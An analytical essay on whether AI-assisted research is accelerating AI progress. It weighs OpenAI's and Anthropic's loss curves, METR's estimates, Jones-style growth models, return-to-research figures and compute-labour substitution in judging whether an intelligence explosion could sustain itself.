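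If the acceleration is real, OpenAI must have increased its training compute faster, found better methods, improved its data, or done several of these. AI could have contributed to the methods and the data, but so could people.

### Two years of research in one model

In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on METR's analysis, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the drop in loss can be explained with little help from AI, because it mostly fits what people already knew about OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from around March 2026, very close to the bend in METR's chart.

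On this account, OpenAI first fixed whatever had gone wrong with its large training runs. It could then use two years of improvements that its researchers had already found, and train on much more compute because its stock of chips had kept growing. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for a few successively larger runs, which may have overlapped. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", without claiming that it is definitely what happened, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

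A rough calculation shows that the explanation could at least account for the size of the effect. The developers of GPT-4.5 said that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a 100-fold increase in scale, so the half step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 should be about 10-fold. With an assumed value for the floor *E*, those two models' losses give the slope of the scaling law. The table extends the law to lower losses and gives effective compute as a multiple of GPT-4's.

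| Log-perplexity | Effective compute, floor of 0 | Effective compute, floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 0.1x | 0.1x |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 1x | 1x |
| 0.80 | 34x | 57x |
| 0.76 | 140x | 360x |
| 0.70 | 1,300x | 11,000x |

At the industry's usual rate of about 15x a year, effective compute grows 225x in two years. GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's, so OpenAI needed roughly 140x to 360x more effective compute to reach a loss of 0.76, which is about two years of ordinary growth. OpenAI could have gained some of this growth all at once if it had been unable to use it earlier.

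The calculation is crude because it rests on a naming convention and two models, and because published estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. If GPT-4 had 20 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 instead of ten, the first estimate for a loss of 0.76 would rise from 140x to about 600x. Ordinary growth would produce even that increase in less than two and a half years, and the 2026 models came more than three years after GPT-4. The fall in 2026 could therefore have happened without research being faster than usual. Over the whole period, OpenAI's loss fell less than expected from ordinary growth, perhaps because the company put much of its efficiency gains into cheaper models.

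The result for GPT-4.5 also fits gw's account. GPT-5.5 only matched a loss that OpenAI had reached at least a year earlier with GPT-4.5, a much more expensive model. Counting only new record lows moves part of the improvement from 2026 to February 2025 and makes the bend less sharp.

The evidence for the history is weak because it rests on a remark by an executive promoting a new model and on what gw calls common knowledge, rather than on records of how much compute OpenAI used. "Two years of research" could also include research that AI sped up towards the end.

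### When AI could have helped

AI is unlikely to have caused the first drop. A model released in February 2026 probably began pretraining in 2025, so its developers had to choose the main methods by about that autumn, when AI gave researchers only modest help.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, helped OpenAI debug the model's own training. But a version capable of this could exist only after much of the pretraining was done, so it could have done little to lower its own pretraining loss.

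AI could have contributed much more to the later models. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026. If its training run took three or four months, OpenAI could have used methods it found as late as the summer, when its researchers were using agents heavily. The chart could therefore show a single straight line after February even if AI-assisted research replaced accumulated human research as the cause of the trend when the accumulated research ran out.

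### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Raschka asks for OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of time, which would be the most useful single addition. If OpenAI mainly scaled up, the 2026 models would lie further along the same curve as the earlier ones. If it also used two years of accumulated improvements, the 2026 models would reach a lower loss with the same compute and so lie on a lower curve. An AI system that keeps finding better methods would move the curve down again with each new model.

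| Evidence | Accumulated human research | Research that AI is accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for a given amount of compute | Falls sharply once, then at the old rate | Keeps falling faster than before |
| Origin of the main methods | Mostly ideas from 2024 and 2025 | Increasingly ideas that AI found or tested in 2026 |
| Loss of the next models | Returns to slower progress | Keeps falling at the new rate or faster |
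| Other companies | Breaks depend on each company's history | Similar breaks wherever researchers use AI heavily |

OpenAI could produce the first kind of evidence without disclosing the size of its frontier models. It could train small models with its 2023, 2025 and 2026 methods, using the same data and compute for each, and publish the losses. It would have to repeat the comparison at several sizes, because some improvements help only large models. The results would show how much its methods had improved in each period, but not how much of the improvement came from AI.

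The origin of the methods is harder to interpret. A researcher may have had an idea in 2024 but no time to test it before an agent implemented it in 2026. The idea would be human, but the company would have got the gain sooner because of AI. Judging AI's contribution would therefore require company records of who thought of each method, when researchers first tested it, and how much work the agents did.

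The easiest evidence for outsiders to check will be the next models' losses, if OpenAI keeps publishing them. At the rate METR measured, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. With effective compute growing 15x a year, the scaling law in the previous table implies that the same drop would take 10 to 15 months, depending on the floor. A model that reached 0.70 within five months would be hard to explain by accumulated research, unless OpenAI had also made another unusually large jump in compute.

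Continued rapid progress would not prove compounding, since a constant uplift from AI could also sustain that pace. Scaling laws predict that the loss curve should flatten when effective compute grows at a constant rate, so a straight line would already mean that this growth is accelerating. Analysts looking for compounding should therefore convert loss into effective compute before comparing model generations.

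### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic uses AI at least as heavily as OpenAI, so its loss is a natural comparison. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to Pachocki. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

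This favours gw's account of why OpenAI's speedup is so large, because Anthropic had no comparable pause and no comparable jump. If AI had been responsible for most of OpenAI's sevenfold change, Anthropic should have shown a change closer to that size. However, the companies used different datasets, and a drop of 0.1 may be much harder to achieve on one than on the other, so we can't treat equal drops as equal progress.

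AI may explain Anthropic's own smaller acceleration, since METR attributed most of the company's speedup by October 2026 to AI. Another possible explanation is the size of Claude Mythos Preview, since a larger model should have a lower loss even if its developers found no better methods. However, METR found no faster growth in Anthropic's training compute.

The curve may also not be fully independent of METR's assessment. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that METR saw Anthropic's loss figures when it estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. If so, the curve was already part of the evidence for that estimate and can't separately confirm it.

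The two curves support nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic got its large gain from reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. While OpenAI was making its gain from reinforcement learning, its pretraining loss hardly changed, but Anthropic's kept falling. Each company's acceleration may therefore partly reflect which stage of training it had neglected.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to support a policy proposal. Companies would agree on limits for loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, two of which Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A company that had reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, and it could use the wait to look for better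 training methods. A flat loss curve under such an agreement would therefore not be evidence that AI had stopped accelerating research.

### Why capability scores did not bend too

Loss and capability can change almost independently. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. That difference is more than a year of progress at the industry's recent rate. Techkoll reports that Kaplan similarly found that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability but hardly changed loss.

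In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index changed slope at the corresponding time. This is puzzling, because a model that predicts text better should, other things being equal, also do better on tests.

In a METR research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output. A reasoning model that gets better at finding and correcting its mistakes over thousands of tokens will score higher on benchmarks, even if it hardly improves at predicting each token. Both indexes let models use many output tokens, so scores on them reflect this skill as well as the quality of pretraining. Techkoll explains that METR thinks the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

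The note is a hypothesis, and METR reviewed it less thoroughly than its full reports. It accounts well for 2024 and 2025, when scores rose quickly and loss was nearly flat. It accounts less well for 2026. For scores to continue along the same line while pretraining improved much faster, models' use of long outputs must have improved more slowly than before, by about enough to cancel the gain. This could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and compute from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but the cancellation would be a considerable coincidence.

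Other explanations assume less. Capability may not rise in proportion to the fall in loss, so a drop of 0.1 near 0.8 may add fewer index points than the same drop near 1.0. The indexes also depend on benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered, and their scores are uncertain by several points. Progress in pretraining may show up mainly in problems that few benchmarks contain, such as the mathematical results that Pachocki associates with a loss of 0.76. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

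AI's contribution can grow from one generation to the next only if lower loss makes a model better at research. The capability scores don't yet show a matching gain in ability, though they may be missing it. Researchers could test METR's explanation by having successive OpenAI models answer benchmark questions without reasoning first. If the explanation is right, these scores should have risen slowly through 2025 and then faster in 2026, when the loss began to improve faster.

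## How strong the feedback must be to sustain acceleration

Better AI models speed up research, but research also gets harder as the easy improvements run out. AI progress can keep accelerating only if the first effect is stronger. Economists compare the two effects using a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995, which can explain why economic growth stayed roughly steady in the 20th century while the number of researchers kept rising. Applied to AI, Jones's model gives a threshold for how strong the feedback must be to sustain acceleration.

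### The growth model

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies the usual form of the model to AI software:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

- ***A*** is the efficiency of the software.
- ***E*** is research effort, the combined work of people, AI systems and experiments.
- ***c*** is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- ***λ*** (lambda) is the return to effort. If it is 1, twice the effort makes progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At 0.6, twice the effort makes progress 1.5 times as fast.
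- ***β*** (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. At 0.5, each doubling of efficiency slows progress by 29% unless effort increases.

Ideas get harder to find partly because each one can be discovered only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that developers have already made.

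If effort never changes, progress slows as *A* rises. The ratio *λ*/*β*, called the return to research, measures how much a lasting increase in effort eventually raises efficiency. If the ratio is 1.2, doubling effort eventually multiplies efficiency by 2^1.2, or about 2.3.

Now suppose that a company stops adding people and chips. Its research effort can then grow only because its AI improves. If a 1% rise in *A* increases effort by *s*%, effort grows as *A*^*s*, and the equation becomes

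growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*sλ* − *β*)

When *sλ* is larger than *β*, the exponent is positive and every improvement makes growth faster, but when *sλ* is smaller, growth slows. Growth therefore accelerates when the feedback strength, *s* × (*λ*/*β*), exceeds 1.

### An example below the threshold

Take a return to research of 1.2 and an *s* of 0.3. Suppose that a company hires a few more researchers, who would eventually raise efficiency by 1% if AI did no research. The better AI adds 0.3% to research effort, which eventually raises efficiency by another 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36%. That gain brings a further 0.13%, then 0.05%, and so on. The total is

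1 / (1 − 0.36) = 1.56%

The feedback increases the original gain by more than half and then fades. *s* would have to be at least 1/1.2, or about 0.83, for the feedback to continue.

| *s* | Feedback strength | Result of an initial 1% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 1.56% in total |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 3.6% in total |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 25% in total |
| 0.83 | 1 | Growth continues at a constant rate |
| 1 | 1.2 | Growth keeps accelerating |

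Feedback can speed up progress substantially without reaching the threshold. If the company keeps adding people and chips at a steady rate, an *s* of 0.3 produces a recurring gain: efficiency eventually grows 1.56 times as fast as it would without AI, and growth stays at that rate. An *s* of 0.5 is enough for a lasting doubling of the growth rate. If *s* rises from 0.3 to 0.6 as models improve, the growth rate more than doubles, but *s* is still below the threshold. Several years of accelerating progress would therefore not prove that the acceleration could sustain itself.

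Above the threshold, progress can speed up quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes a case in which the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, the growth rate is more than ten times its initial value.

### Estimates of the return to research

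The best-known estimates are for a future in which AI does all AI research. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines a doubling of software as any change that doubles the research AI can do on the same chips. This sets *s* to 1, so progress accelerates if the return to research, which the paper calls *r*, is above 1.

They illustrate this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first the chips can run one researcher, and its first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in 1.5 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second case the number of researchers grows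 faster than the number of papers needed per doubling.

They estimate *r* from history by comparing how many times software efficiency has doubled with how many times the total research done on it has doubled. Most of their figures come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of planning problem) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
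| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider the estimate for computer vision the most relevant, and even its range extends below 1. It measures research effort by the number of people publishing in the field, which misses any change in their skill or equipment. It also covers only how efficiently developers can train a model, while the theory depends partly on how efficiently they can run one. The estimate for algorithms in general is much less reliable because it compares typical efficiency gains with the growth of programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States.

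Their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty. This estimate is higher than most of the efficiency figures in the table because it also includes new capabilities and better post-training, which those figures largely omit.

In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start with the figure for computer vision and adjust it five times to reach a more precise median of 1.2.

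| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for easy gains at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate, at least at first.

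The estimate of *r* depends more on the adjustments than on the data. For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden chose a multiplier of 2, between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. If the other adjustments stay the same in proportion, a multiplier of 1.7 gives a final *r* of about 1.0, right on the threshold, and a multiplier of 2.5 gives about 1.5, well above it.

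An *r* of 1.2 would also produce a gentle acceleration. Under the paper's median assumptions about how well researchers work in parallel, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the last. After a thousandfold improvement, progress would be 1.4 times as fast as at the start. The actual increase would be smaller, because the paper predicts that *r* will fall as software approaches its limits. Most of the speedup in the paper's scenario comes from the initial switch to automated research, which is estimated to make software progress about eight times as fast.

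All these estimates assume that *λ* stays constant however large the research effort becomes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. A company with a million AI researchers would need ways to divide the work, avoid duplication and combine the results. The usual threshold would hold if the company's ability to do this improved as fast as the number of researchers grew, but if it improved more slowly, acceleration would be slower or would not continue. Trammell concludes that an explosion on fixed inputs still requires a return to research of at least 1, but that a return above 1 no longer guarantees it.

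### A calibration for current models

AI does not yet do all AI research, so *s* is not 1, and a return to research of 1.2 says little about today's feedback. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current strength by splitting the loop into three parts and multiplying them:

return to research × extra effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency

Together, the last two parts equal *s*.

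For the return to research, they divide the logarithm of the growth in efficiency by the logarithm of the growth in research effort. Efficiency had been growing about 3x a year, and so had effort, judging by staff numbers and chips, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. For the link from efficiency to capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Past models gained about 6.5 points each time their training compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), or 15 points for a tenfold increase. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

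The remaining part would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Acceleration would sustain itself if each additional ECI point increased research effort by at least about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive.

The increase so far seems smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated in March 2026 that AI made researchers four times as productive. If that is right, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them no help, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. In the growth model, this makes *s* about 0.56, so the feedback would eventually multiply an outside gain by 2.3.

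The 9% is probably too high, because the staff probably overestimated the uplift. If the uplift was 2x, the figure falls to 4%. Total research effort also rises less than staff productivity, because experiments need compute. On the other hand, the 9% is an average over a period when AI went from barely useful to writing most of the code. The latest points may add more than the first ones did, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is increasing.

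The result depends just as much on the growth of efficiency, for which published estimates differ widely.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Return to research | Extra effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% |

If overall training efficiency has been growing 10x a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, even a 9% increase would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. A 4% increase would be too small in every row. The finding that feedback is below the threshold is therefore reasonable but not secure.

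Spending offers another way to estimate the missing part. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, the extra effort per ECI point equals the share of the budget that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of a point measured in extra copies of the same model. Cunningham and colleagues cite older estimates that one point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI. No laboratory publishes this share, but OpenAI's is probably rising fast, given how much more of its research compute now goes to internal coding by AI.

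In a research note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Holding compute fixed also leaves out a feedback loop through money, in which a company with better models earns more and can buy more chips. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. It puts the chance at 65% for better chip designs and 80% for making more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates the loops together. With software research fully automated and only 5% automation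 in other sectors, simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. The chip loops can be stronger than the software loop, but they are slower because people have to build factories and power stations.

### Davidson's three links

Davidson also divides the loop into three links. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. In November 2026 he reconsidered each link in light of METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

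Davidson now thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he once thought. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of capability at the old rate of progress, and this provided more extra labour than he had expected.

Between August 2025 and October 2026, the staff's own estimates of their uplift rose from 1.5x to 12x, an eightfold increase. Anthropic's version of the index rose about 30 points over that period, equal to two years of progress at the old rate, so each point brought about 7% more output per person. The polls are very imprecise, and a point on Anthropic's index is not exactly the same as one on Epoch AI's, but they don't suggest that the return per point has risen to 15%. The feedback could be much stronger than Davidson expected and still be too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

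**From labour to effort.** More labour helps less if researchers must wait for compute to run their experiments. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute. Davidson first wrote in the post that this rules out strong bottleneck views, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute accelerates too. Six days later he wrote only that it counts against the most extreme view, and he now considers the link from labour to effort slightly stronger than before.

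The weaker wording is better supported. METR only guessed that AI caused most of the speedup, and a doubling does not show whether compute will limit progress at several times today's pace. The threshold depends on this distinction. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when labour can't replace compute, software alone can cause an intelligence explosion only if ideas get easier to find.

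Davidson thinks the link from effort to capability is a bit stronger than he had thought, because part of the recent speedup came from progress becoming easier. People who doubt that AI caused the speedup should raise their estimate of this link more, since something else must then explain why the same effort produced more. He allows that other inputs, such as hiring or compute for experiments, may have grown faster instead.

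Even if progress did become easier, it may not stay easy. If Anthropic gained a lot by expanding reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suggests, its return to research was unusually high for a year or so. Using that year to predict the next decade would overestimate the strength of the feedback.

Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way". Because the effects of the links are multiplied together, strong evidence for one can't make up for ignorance about another. If a new model provides 20% more labour but only a third of that becomes research effort, research effort grows by less than 7%.

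### The recursive reproduction number

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, to judge whether an outbreak will grow. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

*R* = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, and *χ* (chi) is the share of that potential that reaches the next model after testing, integration and training. The denominator, *σ* (sigma), is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If *R* is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. This is essentially the same threshold as in the growth model, with *χa* in place of *sλ* and *σ* in place of *β*.

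Separating *χ* from *a* shows how a better model can fail to strengthen the feedback. If a new model doubles *a* but produces so much code that the fraction of its work people can check and use falls by half, *R* does not change. *χ* also differs from the degree of automation, since a laboratory where people efficiently review and adopt AI's ideas can have a higher *χ* than a fully automated one whose results often fail.

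In Burtsev's basic model, fast progress is also poor evidence of self-amplification. Extra money or staff speeds up research, but the remaining problems get harder correspondingly faster, so *R* stays the same. A company could progress quickly with an *R* of 0.5, while another with an *R* of 1.1 might look ordinary at first.

The length of the development cycle limits how fast an amplifying process can grow. Even with unlimited research capacity, an improvement can multiply by at most *R* per cycle. If *R* is 1.2 and a model's improvement takes six months to affect research, the improvement can grow by a factor of at most 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 per year. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or raise *R*.

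Acceleration can also end by itself. In Burtsev's simulations, *R* rises as AI becomes better integrated into research, then falls as the remaining improvements get harder. Without feedback, the simulated AI takes 24 years to get halfway to the limit of its research paradigm. With weak feedback, where *R* never reaches 1, it takes 21 years. If *R* rises slightly above 1 for a while and then falls back, it takes 13 years. A temporary acceleration can therefore have a lasting effect, and a new research paradigm could start another acceleration.

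The whole industry might also pass the threshold before any one company does. If each of two laboratories has an *R* of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, together they have an *R* of 1.1. Evidence from Anthropic alone therefore calls for caution. But laboratories keep many of their best methods secret, so they should contribute much less to each other's progress than they would if research were open.

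Nobody has measured *a*, *χ* or *σ* for a real laboratory, so Burtsev chose these parameters to illustrate different outcomes, not to forecast them. The simulations show which measurements are missing, and that researchers would have to repeat those measurements over several development cycles.

### Does Anthropic's evidence imply compounding acceleration?

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic makes a stronger claim than any of these models supports by itself. Even if Claude never develops good judgement about what to research, the essay argues, "a conservative reading of our evidence still implies compounding acceleration". The argument has four premises:

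1. Most AI progress comes from incremental work, not rare breakthroughs.
2. Claude can do most of the incremental work, at almost no cost in human time.
3. People can therefore concentrate on setting directions, which is less than a tenth of the work, and each person can steer much more research.
4. This already makes Anthropic much faster than it was before it had effective AI tools.

Anthropic observes that breakthroughs such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly scale things up, see what breaks and fix it. This is a fair description of how researchers spend their time, but most of the gains may come from the breakthroughs. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gained by 2023 to two changes, one of them the Transformer. If a few ideas produce most of the progress, automating everything else will speed it up by less than one would expect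 from the hours saved. The counterargument is that finding such an idea and making it work often takes hundreds of routine experiments.

The evidence that Claude can do the work is good for experiments with a fixed goal, such as Anthropic's code-speedup test, but weaker for ordinary research. Human review of Claude's code is already a bottleneck. The work also still requires compute, as the essay acknowledges, so it is not almost free even at "almost no cost in human time."

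**Concentrating on direction.** If setting directions used to take 5% of researchers' time and AI took over the other 95%, each person could steer 20 times as much research. The conservative reading assumes that Claude never gets good at choosing directions, so people must keep doing this at their own speed, and 20 times is the most they can gain. Once they spend all their time on it, a better model can't free any more. In the growth model, *s* would then fall towards zero, and the acceleration would stop.

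The ceiling is less strict if better execution makes each chosen direction more valuable, for example because agents test an idea more thoroughly or turn a vague suggestion into a successful method. Output could then keep rising with the same amount of human judgement. The argument depends on how far execution can make up for judgement, which Anthropic did not measure.

The premise that the company becomes much faster is the best supported, although "much faster" is generous for a speedup that Anthropic and METR both put at around 2x.

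The conclusion does not follow even if all four premises are true. The premises describe how much AI helps now, while compounding depends on whether each improvement leads to a larger one. A company could become twice as fast with a feedback strength of 0.5, then continue at that rate without accelerating further. To show that acceleration compounds, Anthropic would need a fifth premise, that AI's contribution to research grows quickly enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. The essay gives some evidence that the contribution is growing, such as the rise from 3x to 52x in the code-speedup test, but none about how quickly the research is getting harder.

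Anthropic may mean something weaker by "compounding". In one of the essay's three possible futures, titled "compounding efficiency gains", people keep setting directions while organisations become steadily more productive. If the word only means that improvements help to produce further improvements, the claim is almost certainly true, since this happens even at a feedback strength of 0.36. The essay also includes a future in which the trend stalls because judgement, chips or energy run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely, but it would be impossible if existing evidence already implied compounding acceleration in the stronger sense.

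## What can stop a gain from carrying over to the next generation

A company can have an AI that is excellent at finding improvements and still see little acceleration. Testing improvements takes compute. Some help only in very large training runs, and others depend on data that may become harder to produce. Many lose their value when the company changes its chips or its network design.

### Whether labour can replace compute

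A company that got ten times as many researchers but no extra chips couldn't run ten times as many experiments. Its researchers could still choose experiments more carefully, make them smaller or stop the hopeless ones early. How far extra labour can make up for missing compute depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between the two. If *σ* is above 1 they are substitutes, if it is below 1 they are complements, and at 0 extra labour is useless without extra compute.

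The usual formula combines research compute *K* and labour *L* as follows, where *γ* is the weight on compute:

research effort = [*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The table gives the growth in research effort when compute stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

| *σ* | 10x the labour | 100x the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
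| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 35x | No ceiling |

Greenblatt's rule of thumb for the speed of research is the case where *σ* is 1, with slightly more weight on labour.

The 2.58 comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy much more compute per employee. In the data, compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% rise in relative wages, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

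A second estimate replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. This gave a *σ* of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it implies that labour can't replace these experiments at all.

The two versions give different results because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was while the largest models come to need 1,000 times as much of it, an experiment at that size costs 100 times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout the period. This looks like a switch to a cheaper input in the first version, and like paying more and more for something they couldn't do without in the second.

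If research needs experiments at close to frontier scale, efficiency gains relieve the compute shortage less than one might expect. A faster kernel reduces the compute time needed for each experiment, but also for training the next frontier model. If the company uses the saving to train a larger model, its experiments have to grow too, and it can run no more of them than before.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio is also in doubt for OpenAI itself, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that its experiments in 2024 used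 nine times as much compute as its final training runs, which is 27 times the ratio Whitfill and Wu used.

The first estimate has better data, but adding the size of the largest models to the calculation changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. Calculating compute prices another way also lowers the first estimate to 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements. A value slightly below 1 would rule out endless acceleration but still allow a very large one. At 0.89, with equal weights, extra labour could raise research effort about 300-fold before it hit the ceiling.

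Anthropic's recent progress is better evidence about whether *σ* is low. Cotra calculated that the company's efficiency gains must have come two to three times as fast as before, while compute grew no faster. If *σ* were 0.5 and labour and compute had equal weights, extra labour alone could not more than double research effort. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the speedup, either *σ* is above 0.5 or compute has less weight than labour. This provides little evidence about whether compute would limit research at ten times the old pace.

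AI could also ease the limit by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier's size is good enough, a company can run 1,000 tests with the compute needed for one at full size. Whitfill and Wu point out that such a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion, because people already use small tests. It would matter if AI kept getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

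### Innovations that need large runs

Some innovations save the same proportion of compute at every size, while others save a larger proportion as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues found that the savings from switching from the LSTM to the Transformer grow with size. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

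They then estimated how much each change had contributed by 2023, for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations. Because the gains multiply, the last column gives each change's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every size | 2.6x | 12% |
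| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

By this estimate, two innovations whose value depends on scale account for 88% of the progress. Someone still training small models with 10^16 operations would have gained only about 20x in a decade, less than the 32x from hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law.

Innovations whose benefits grow with compute carry over very well as long as compute keeps growing. But theories of self-sustaining acceleration usually hold compute fixed, which removes this source of growth. An estimate of the return to research based on past efficiency gains would be too high, because it would include gains that came from buying more chips.

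The 88% figure depends on a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. The two innovations still account for most of the gain even if the measured difference between the Transformer and LSTM slopes is off by 25%. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which is harder to dismiss.

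On the other hand, they may underestimate the gain from mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token, because they count it as a constant 2x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, 7x at 10^22 operations in one and 20x at 10^20 in the other. Both found that the gain grows with scale, though their estimates of its size clearly differ.

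### How often companies measure progress

How much scale inflates estimates of past progress depends on what a new model is compared with. Suppose a company trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models and discovers nothing new. Its efficiency seems to rise 63% a year compared with an LSTM, according to Gundlach and colleagues, but doesn't rise at all compared with an ordinary Transformer, because the gain over a Transformer is assumed to stay at 2x.

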